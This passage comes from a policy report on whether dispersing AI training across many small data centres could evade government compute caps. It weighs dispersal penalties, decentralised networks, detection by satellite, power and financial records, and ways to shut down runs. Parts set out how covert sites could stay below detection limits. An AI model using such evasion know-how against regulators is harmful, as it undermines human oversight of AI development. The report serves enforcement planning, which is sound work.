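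Closing even a 1% gap in loss takes a lot of compute. In these experiments, each time the researchers doubled the size of an ordinary model, they also doubled its training data, which quadrupled the compute and lowered the loss by about 6.4%. At that rate, closing the 1.1% gap for the 2.4-billion-parameter model would take about 25% more compute, and closing the 3.9% gap for the smallest model would take more than twice the original compute.

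Epoch AI reads the same experiments as showing that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, or k = 1.5. It then estimates that 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a run at one site, and describes this as a naive calculation. Epoch AI gives no formula, but the figure follows if every eightfold increase in the number of copies multiplies the compute by 1.5:

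k = 1.5^(ln M / ln 8)

Multiplying the penalty by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in copies gives a penalty of about 6.0 for ten thousand copies, since ten thousand is about 8 to the power of 4.43 and 1.5 to the power of 4.43 is 6.0. The same rule gives roughly 2.5 for a hundred copies, which is the penalty in the worked example.

Other readings of the data give quite different penalties. Charles and colleagues fitted a single equation to all their results, and extending it to 10,000 copies gives a penalty of nearly nine. Starting from only the gap for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested with eight copies, gives a penalty of less than three.

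| Copies | Epoch AI's reading | Equation fitted to all models | 2.4-billion-parameter model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 2.7 |

The disagreement matters to a developer because, in the worked example, dispersal lost money at any penalty above 3, even with no risk of detection. The penalty reaches 3 at about 100 copies under the equation for all models, at about 280 under Epoch AI's rule, and at more than 20,000 under the reading from the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

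The lower figures are doubtful because each copy trains on only its own share of the batch. If 10,000 copies divided a batch of 63 million tokens, each would get about 6,300, or a few pages of text, and a gradient from so little text is a poor guide to what the whole model should learn. The developer could use a bigger batch, but Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grows much more slowly than the number of copies, and bigger batches leave fewer updates for the same amount of data. The copies in the experiments also exchanged results every 30 steps. Slow connections would require longer gaps between exchanges, which increase the loss.

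However, frontier models are hundreds of times larger than 2.4 billion parameters, and the penalty tends to shrink as models grow. Charles and colleagues also trained models on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of data, as companies often do, and DiLoCo held up just as well with up to four copies. On balance, the penalty at eight copies is probably below 1.5 for a large model. The experiments can hardly support a confident estimate for thousands of copies, because they stopped at eight and the extrapolation covers more than a thousandfold increase.

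There can also be fewer copies than sites, because several sites with fast links between them can train one copy together by ordinary data parallelism and use DiLoCo only for exchanges with more distant groups. A hundred sites in eight such groups would incur roughly the penalty for eight copies. The worked example assumed a hundred copies for the hundred-site developer, so it overstated the penalty for any developer that could group its sites this way. The fast links within each group would, however, cost money and give inspectors something else to look for.

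### What the demonstration runs achieved

Prime Intellect used the basic method outside a laboratory in 2024 for its decentralised training run, INTELLECT-1. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the model's 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens required around 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The contributors compressed their results to 8 bits and exchanged them every 100 steps. They typically computed for 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so the chips were waiting about 16% of the time.

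Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute, scores about the same. This suggests that decentralised training did little to reduce INTELLECT-1's capabilities, but the comparison covers only two models, and Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming.

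Other groups have trained larger models since. Nous Research's Consilience has 40 billion parameters, and at the end of 2025 Covenant AI was training Covenant72B, which has 72 billion, using SparseLoCo, a method that combines DiLoCo with heavy compression. According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised runs completed by then had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks that known techniques could close much of this gap. Stronger compression would let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times as large, which would need about 64 times the compute, and better overlap between communication and computing could add another factor of four. Getting enough chips for such networks is a separate problem.

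The most important recent experiments come from Google, whose engineers wanted to protect large runs from hardware failures. In ordinary training, and in the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its weights to a central program, the syncer. The syncer can proceed with a single group's results, although it waits briefly for more if there is time. It counts results more heavily when they come from groups that have processed more data. A group that breaks down misses a few rounds and later catches up.

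Douillard and colleagues found that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on eight decoupled groups of chips did about as well on benchmarks as ordinary ones. They also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for an ordinary system that could carry on without its failed chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, makes the difference look larger by quoting 27% instead of 58%, which is the result for a system that has to stop whenever a chip fails.

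The announcement also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. Douillard says that data centres could reach this bandwidth largely with the internet connections they already have. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

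These results make a penalty close to 1 plausible for a few sites but don't establish it. Benchmark scores are too noisy to reveal a 1% gap in loss, which could still amount to a quarter of the compute. In one comparison, the conventional models averaged 64.4% and the decoupled ones 64.1%, a difference that could be chance. The runs were also small. Google's experiment, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1.

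Decoupling could matter to enforcement even if the penalty turned out to be higher. If authorities closed one of eight sites during an ordinary run, the other seven would have to stop until engineers had reorganised the work. In a decoupled run they would continue, and the developer would lose about an eighth of its capacity. Google's engineers also added groups mid-run, going from four to eight or sixteen for part of the training, and found no drop in benchmark scores. In another test they combined two generations of chips that ran at different speeds. A developer could therefore replace a lost site with whatever hardware it could get. The syncer remains a weak point because every group depends on it, but it runs on ordinary processors and would be much easier to move than a site full of AI chips.

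### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers now follow it with a lot of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as proving a theorem or writing a piece of code, and a program scores them automatically. The developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, then repeats the process with the improved model.

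This work is easier to disperse because most of it is generating attempts, which computers can do without exchanging data with each other. Each computer needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back only text. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the weights take up 64 gigabytes, while an attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes. Developers often let these computers use weights that are two to five updates old, so that new weights can arrive while they keep generating. Only the computers that adjust the weights need fast connections, and they can all be at one site.

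Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2. More than 800 contributing machines generated attempts for QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and according to Epoch AI they used four times as much compute as the machines that did the updates. If generating attempts carried no dispersal penalty at all, and a share s of a project's total compute went into it, the penalty for the project as a whole would be:

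k_total = s + (1 − s) × k

With a k of 2.46 for the rest of the work, the overall penalty would be 1.73 if half the compute went to generating attempts and 1.29 if four-fifths did. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because attempts generated by an outdated model are less useful for training and the developer has to process them again with the current weights. But if companies continue to shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the penalty for dispersal will fall even without progress in DiLoCo.

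INTELLECT-2 also started from a model that another company had pretrained. Anyone who can download a good model can skip pretraining, the stage that is hardest to disperse, and closing the sites where developers pretrain new models would not stop them. A single site still has advantages for the training that follows. Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same type.

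## How much compute dispersed sites can gather

A dispersed run needs chips, however low the dispersal penalty. A start-up or a group of volunteers would have to gather them from other people, while a company with a large cluster would only have to move its own to dispersed sites. Forecasts about decentralised training usually concern start-ups, so they are little help in predicting what the owner of a million chips could do under pressure from enforcement.

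### Networks that pool other people's chips

The largest active decentralised network that Epoch AI could find in December 2025 was Covenant AI's Templar, with an effective speed of about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A frontier data centre could reach about 3 × 10^20, roughly 300 times as much. However, decentralised training runs had grown about 20 times a year since 2020, or 600,000 times in total, while frontier runs grew about 5 times a year.

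If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, around mid-2031. Epoch AI therefore expects them not to catch up this decade, and it doubts that the networks can keep growing so fast. Frontier companies have little reason to join such networks, because they can afford more efficient data centres. The world has more than enough other AI chips, but a network can use only those whose owners agree to lend them or rent them out.

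Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how much compute dispersed sites could gather. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days at that rate, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin miners, who are paid for their work, own about $30 billion of equipment. Their machines can't train AI models, but the same money would buy roughly a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

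From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. It says this leaves room for three to six years of growth. That seems too long, because networks growing 20-fold a year would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. The largest ordinary runs would also have grown by then, so their thousandfold lead over the largest decentralised runs would shrink only to between 20-fold and 160-fold.

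Results from 2026 suggest that growth has already slowed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run that Templar was working on when Epoch AI made its estimate. The run trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1.7 times the compute of Nous Research's earlier Consilience run. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, but the organisers capped each round at 20, and the average round had 17, most of them with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have 160 chips, which would fit in three of Nvidia's current racks.

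The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues give imply a speed of 7 to 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second, about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for Templar. Epoch AI may have counted chips that did not contribute to this run. By the lower figure, a frontier site was about 4,000 times faster than Templar, not 300 times. The chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections weren't the main problem. The organisers had trouble finding participants, and lengthened the training schedule because fewer took part than planned.

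Home computers add less compute than one might expect from how many there are. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* a 40-day run by Pluralis Research on 330 machines, most of them with consumer chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the network achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. But the whole run used only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, around a twentieth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

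0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 and calls it the largest decentralised model on record, but the number of parameters doesn't show how much compute went into training. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan for a far larger run on the network that hosted Covenant-72B, but no result from the planned run is known so far. Nous Research, by contrast, announces in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that its network will train several models in parallel, which leaves fewer chips for any one of them.

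Epoch AI's forecast is about catching up with the largest training runs, which keep growing. If a government capped training, those runs would stop growing, and a network could match them by reaching a fixed size. A network as powerful as Folding@home would fall well short of the largest runs of 2025, but a network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin could match them.

### Breaking up a cluster

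The owner of a large cluster doesn't need to recruit anyone, but few buildings can accommodate the heavy, liquid-cooled racks that new AI chips come in. Lenovo's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 Nvidia chips and draws 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. Liquid carries away about 118 kilowatts of the heat and air carries away 18. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* gives the weight as 1,360 kilograms and the number of cable connections as 1,908. Introl installs such systems, so it has some interest in making the job sound difficult.

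A developer who spread 100,000 of these chips across a hundred sites would have to move about 1,390 racks, which together weigh 1,900 tonnes and draw 188 megawatts. Each site would receive about 14 racks and need just under two megawatts.

A truck or two could carry the racks for one site. The building is harder to arrange, because its floor must bear about two tonnes per square metre under the racks and it needs a water system to carry away the heat. The largest cooling unit listed in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* handles 1,350 kilowatts, so each site would need two. An older server room might have enough electricity but be able to cool only racks that draw a tenth as much power. The developer also couldn't scatter the racks around an office building. NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure*, a guide for the H100 generation, warns that cable length limits how far apart racks can be.

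Newer chips need fewer buildings, but the buildings must be better equipped. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a standard unit of 1,152 Rubin chips that needs five megawatts of power and cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. One Rubin chip equals about nine H100s at 8-bit precision by GIGABYTE's figures, so one unit equals about 10,000 H100s. A hundred sites of this size could do the million-chip run from the earlier example if there were no dispersal penalty.

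Cooling equipment is inexpensive compared with AI hardware. DIGITIMES reports that the liquid cooling in a Vera Rubin rack costs about $55,710, roughly 2% of the cost that Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design implies for a rack of the previous generation. That figure excludes the building's own water system.

The delay matters more. RDP's *GB300 NVL72 anatomy of a 120 kW rack scale AI factory*, a vendor's guide, allows 16 weeks for an installation, which is longer than the 90-day run. The first three weeks go to studies of the floor, water and electricity. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, a competitor's largest run would become about 1.6 times as big in those 16 weeks. The developer could prepare all hundred sites at once if it found enough electricians and plumbers, but any site without a suitable grid connection would take longer.

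Every site also needs technicians and spare parts. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty chips or memory. At the same rate, a site with 1,000 chips would have an interruption about every two days. A decoupled run could continue at the other sites, but someone would still have to repair the faulty one.

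Small sites also need more spares in total. If a large site averaged 100 failed parts between deliveries, it would need to stock about 125 to be 99% sure of having enough. If the developer divided the same hardware among a hundred sites, each would average one failure but would need four spares to be equally sure, or 400 altogether. The sites could share a depot, but deliveries would be more frequent and repairs would take longer.

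A developer that planned ahead could avoid much of this by sending its next deliveries of chips to small sites and leaving its existing cluster alone. GIGABYTE lists an eight-chip Rubin server that draws about 24 kilowatts, and NVIDIA sells a version of its B300 system for "more traditional data centers". Factory-built modules are also shortening construction times, according to ASHRAE, an engineering society that specialises in heating and cooling. This dispersal would be gradual and could begin before any order. A developer that waited for the order would have to pay for the move while its chips sat idle.

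### Fewer chips for longer

A developer with too few chips can also train for longer, since half as many chips do the same work in twice the time. Very long runs are normally a poor choice, because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated where the limit lies. If the useful work that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that must finish by a fixed date achieves an amount of work proportional to:

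L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. That makes g about 1.4 and the longest sensible run 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and at that rate would reach the limit around 2027.

Enforcement could raise this limit. If government restrictions on research stopped algorithms from improving, while chips improved as before, g would fall to 0.3 and the longest sensible run would be about 3.3 years. The run that takes a million H100-equivalents 90 days would need about 345,000 over 8.6 months, but only 74,000 over 3.3 years. The developer would have to keep the run going undetected for all 3.3 years, with nothing to sell until the end.

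### Better algorithms

Compute matters to a government worried about dangerous models because capable models need a lot of it. The compute needed for a given level of performance falls every year as developers find better algorithms and training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found it falling by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025.

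MIRI's estimate is high partly because it measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to match what someone else has already achieved. It also includes improvements made after pretraining. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a dispersed developer that wants to match an existing model, but the estimate depends on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without improving a model as much at real work. Each estimate also relies on few models, whose developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

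Dispersed runs may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the results may not hold for runs a million times larger.

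Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the rest. Some of that data comes from stronger models, whose answers a developer can use to train a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A developer using dispersed sites could do the same with any strong model it can use, but a cap on new models would also limit how strong those models could be.

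How long a cap would last depends heavily on the rate, which is uncertain. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as the million-chip run. The table shows how many years would pass before a run the size of Folding@home's hypothetical one, or of Covenant-72B, could reach that capability if the networks did not grow.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 2 × 10^25 FLOP is enough (Folding@home) | Years until 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP is enough (Covenant-72B) |
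|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| 3 times | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 50 times | 1.3 | 2.2 |

A dispersal penalty of 2.5 would add ten months to these times if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, but only five months if it fell by a factor of 10. But at the faster rate, the longest sensible run would shrink to less than five months, so a dispersed developer would need more chips at once.

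A regulator trying to keep a capability out of reach would therefore have to lower its compute threshold every year. If the threshold had to fall tenfold each year, it would drop from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 within two years, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold capabilities back for more than a few months. Restricting research is more practical because relatively few people can advance the frontier, but some of them might move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

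Preventing a model's training is also much easier than controlling its use afterwards. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a cap came after a dangerous model had been trained, inspectors would have to look for clusters of a few chips, which could run copies of it.

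## How detection changes as sites shrink and multiply

In the worked example, a run spread over a hundred sites was profitable only if inspectors had no more than a 0.11% chance of finding each site. Small sites are harder to spot from above or in electricity records than large ones. But the whole run still needs as many chips, and usually more because of the dispersal penalty. It also needs more buildings and staff, so some kinds of evidence increase as the sites multiply.

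### How researchers find large sites

On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI's public database held 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI identifies sites in satellite images by looking for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together. It can often start from a rough location. When its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for recently cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

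The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's size:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method fails if researchers misidentify the equipment. The researchers first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

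According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database started with 13 sites, all in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate that it covered 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the original 13 sites made up the 15%, they averaged more than 1% of the world's compute each, while the 83 added since average about 0.4%. The comparison is rough because the sites and the world total both kept growing, but it suggests that the same gain in coverage now requires finding more sites.

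Coverage also depends on the country. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that in early 2025 an older database, built mainly from company disclosures and news reports, included 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Large sites can also be hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

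### What fades as a site gets smaller

The best public evidence on smaller sites comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the program recognised every test site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four below that size. Cooling is the main reason for the difference, as the table shows.

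| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is suspicious, though a chiller on a mid-sized building is not.

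Four misses are weak evidence about how hard small sites are to find. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, and even a 5% chance of detection per site would be far too high for the developer with a hundred sites. The 10-megawatt limit also applies to electricity rather than compute. Based on the figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips, 10 megawatts can now support about 20,000 H100-equivalents, and later chips will probably raise that number.

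Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink. A gigawatt site draws about as much as a city. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt site but might mistake it for a factory, a university or one of the 137 bitcoin mines that US officials have identified, which average 75 megawatts each. A 0.1-megawatt site would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That is an average of 0.15 megawatts.

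A high, steady power load doesn't prove that a customer is training AI, because climate simulations and financial modelling can produce similar loads. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that smaller violations may require more precise energy monitoring. They also consider infrared imaging promising because chips give off so much heat, but a small site gives off less.

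The available detection methods also depend on who is looking. A government can photograph another country's data centres from space without permission, but it needs access to the airspace to send aircraft and usually needs the utility's cooperation to read meters. Ground sensors that pick up vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to a site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

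### Evidence that grows with the number of sites

Suppose a developer wanted to finish the earlier 90-day run, which takes a million H100-equivalents at one site, using sites of 10,000 each. Without a dispersal penalty, it would need 100 sites. With a penalty of 1.5, which assumes that fast links join the sites into eight groups, it would need 150. If every site trained its own copy of the model, the penalty would be about 3, based on Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, and the developer would need about 300 sites.

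The developer would therefore need up to three million H100-equivalents. Tracking individual chips from the factory works equally well however large a building they end up in. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that if authorities tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the rules took effect. But today's tracking has large gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, is about two-thirds of what the run would need at one site, though these chips presumably went to many buyers.

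Dispersed sites also leave financial records. Epoch AI estimates capital costs of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. A gigawatt of new capacity split among a hundred sites would cost at least that much, and a penalty of 3 would raise the cost to about $114 billion. Banks, lenders and auditors could notice spending on that scale without knowing where any of the sites were. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends forensic accounting for this reason, along with chip tracking and whistleblowing. A state that funded its own training run would leave fewer financial records for outsiders to examine.

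A small site employs fewer people than a large one, but hundreds of small sites could employ more in total. If each site had five technicians, 150 to 300 sites would have 750 to 1,500. If each technician knew the run was illegal and had a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be between 53% and 78%. That chance would be much lower if most technicians thought they were working at an ordinary data centre.

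Dispersal also creates traffic that training at a single site doesn't. In an ordinary run, chips exchange large amounts of data inside the building, so *How to Catch a GPU* says outside network monitoring is likely to provide a weak signal at best. In a dispersed run, some of that data has to travel between sites. Kryś and colleagues think authorities might detect it, though not easily, from its volume and destination addresses. Training methods that reduce traffic between sites, such as DiLoCo, would weaken the signal.

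More sites also give inspectors more chances to find the first one. Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 secret sites are scattered among 10,000 ordinary data centres, and a monitoring system flags half of the secret sites and 5% of the others. Only one in eleven of the 550 flagged sites would belong to the training run, but inspectors visiting them in random order would reach the first secret site on about their eleventh visit, on average. If there were only one secret site of the same size, the system would miss it half the time, and when it was flagged, inspectors would need about 250 visits on average to reach it. A method that is poor at recognising any one small site can therefore still be useful against a hundred of them.

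### Checking what a site is doing

Inspectors who reach a data centre have to establish what its chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification for this. One uses security features built into the chips. Others use equipment outside the chips, such as taps on network cables and sensors that measure physical signs of computing. The rest rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

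Network taps and sensors need physical access, so they are mainly useful for checking that a declared site is doing what its operator claims. Inspectors are more likely to learn about an undeclared site from someone who knows of it. Dispersal makes equipment-based monitoring more expensive because each site needs its own devices and regular visits.

A visit to a small site may also reveal less. Ansari reports that, under cooperative conditions, programs can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. Accuracy falls when a developer divides the training among several providers.

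Intelligence agencies may have better methods, but there is little public evidence of what they can do. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help, which suggests that IFP considers their present methods inadequate.

### Three ways to arrange a run

The table compares a single gigawatt site with Epoch AI's design for 23 linked sites and with the small sites described above. The 23 sites would support a training run about 17 times larger than either of the other two options would, so their total power isn't comparable with the others'.

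| | One site | 23 large sites | 150–300 small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per site | 1 GW | 300–800 MW | 10 MW |
| Extra compute needed | None | Up to 5% | 50–200% |
| Visible from above | Yes | Yes | At the limit of public methods |
| Links between sites | None | 4,800 km of dedicated fibre | Ordinary links, faster within any groups |
| Capacity lost if one site closes | All | About 4% | Less than 1% |

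Dividing a run among sites of several hundred megawatts does almost nothing to hide it. Each of the 23 sites would be far larger than the smallest in Epoch AI's database, which draw less than 50 megawatts. Outsiders might still not know that the sites were working together. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a data centre or how much of it, so a regulator might need contracts or network records to establish that the sites were connected.

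At 10 megawatts, satellite images become unreliable, but a public estimate from 2023 puts the number of data centres this size or larger at only 335 to 1,325 worldwide. The estimate probably misses many, especially in China. Even so, adding 150 to 300 sites would be noticeable. At 0.1 megawatts, the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and the run would need at least a hundred times as many sites as at 10 megawatts. The developer would gain little from using sites that small unless it could find tens of thousands of premises and people to run them.

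Authorities also have less time to find small sites. If equipping them takes 16 weeks and training takes 90 days, authorities have about 200 days from the start of installation to the end of the run. A large site takes months or years to build, and its cleared land is visible from space long before the chips arrive.

### Estimates for covert projects

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A*. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's authors estimated that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

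Epoch AI's 46% is much lower, but it measures what a small team has located from mostly public sources. The higher figures are based on the assumption that governments could use the customer records of chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and that both sides would let inspectors in. They are therefore estimates of what governments could find under a working agreement, and may be far too optimistic for one government acting alone.

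A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* discussion of further research quotes the group's estimate of how much compute China could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that both governments act competently. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which fits within the range only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents, so the estimate evidently refers to a future stock of chips.

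The 1.5 million figure is an estimate of how much compute a state could divert. A reply to the comment points out that it doesn't yet account for detection. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. It considers only a state with a year to prepare, and a company reacting to a sudden order would probably divert less.

A covert project of this size might still matter less if legal projects continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the compute, a period of rapid AI progress driven by AI systems themselves would go about six times more slowly, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. In its scenario, legal projects continue and stay ahead. If an agreement instead stopped all frontier training, a covert project would have no legal competitors and could take the lead even if it progressed slowly.

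### Finding a site and stopping the run

Closing a gigawatt site stops a training run that depends on it, at least until the developer finds other chips, but closing one of a hundred small sites might barely slow the run. Suppose a 90-day run is split equally among a hundred sites, the remaining sites can carry on at full efficiency, and the developer doesn't replace any it loses. If authorities closed one site a week from the first day, the run would take about 97 days. They would have to close about four a week to prevent it from ever finishing. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so even a complete shutdown might only interrupt the work unless authorities also secured the copies.

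If one company controls all the sites, authorities who find one may be able to identify the company and order it to shut down the rest. This works only if their courts can enforce the order against the company, or if the government of the country where the other sites are located agrees to help. Otherwise, authorities have to find and close each site separately.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of central control that most networks retain. A single server may combine the results from all the computers, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. Authorities can act against either the server or the organisation. The organisers of the Covenant-72B run, for example, limited how many participants could contribute to each round, so they could presumably also have stopped the run.

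In a fully peer-to-peer network, neither would exist. The computers would exchange results directly, check each other's work with cryptographic proofs and let new machines join without anyone's approval. If one failed or its owner switched it off, the others would reorganise and continue, and a replacement could get what it needed from them. Some developers were aiming to build such a network in 2025. People working on decentralised AI call the result the "no off-switch" problem, and Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution to it.

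A decentralised training network might still be easy to find, because it would have to recruit contributors and today's decentralised projects publish their methods and results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitoring public research could work against rule-breakers who make no effort to hide, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency collects scientific papers to check on nuclear programmes. But authorities could know about a run from its first day and still have no single operator they could order to stop it. They would have to pursue the contributors individually, or wait until someone tried to use the finished model on a large scale, which would normally require specialised chips in a data centre.

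## What studies of policing and customs found

Police and customs officers have far more experience than AI regulators of targeting an activity in one place and seeing whether it moves elsewhere. Most studies of street crime have found little displacement, but studies of smuggling have found a lot. Like smugglers, AI developers plan ahead and have a lot of money at stake, but they also need scarce equipment, which few smugglers do.

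### How researchers measure displacement

Researchers usually compare three areas. The treated area gets the extra enforcement. The buffer around it is where offenders seem most likely to go. The control area is far enough away to be unaffected, so it shows how crime would have changed anyway.

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a way to combine the three, the weighted displacement quotient:

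WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the treated area, the buffer and the control area, before (0) and after (1) enforcement begins. Here is an invented example:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated area (A) | 200 | 120 |
| Buffer (B) | 100 | 110 |
| Control area (C) | 1,000 | 900 |

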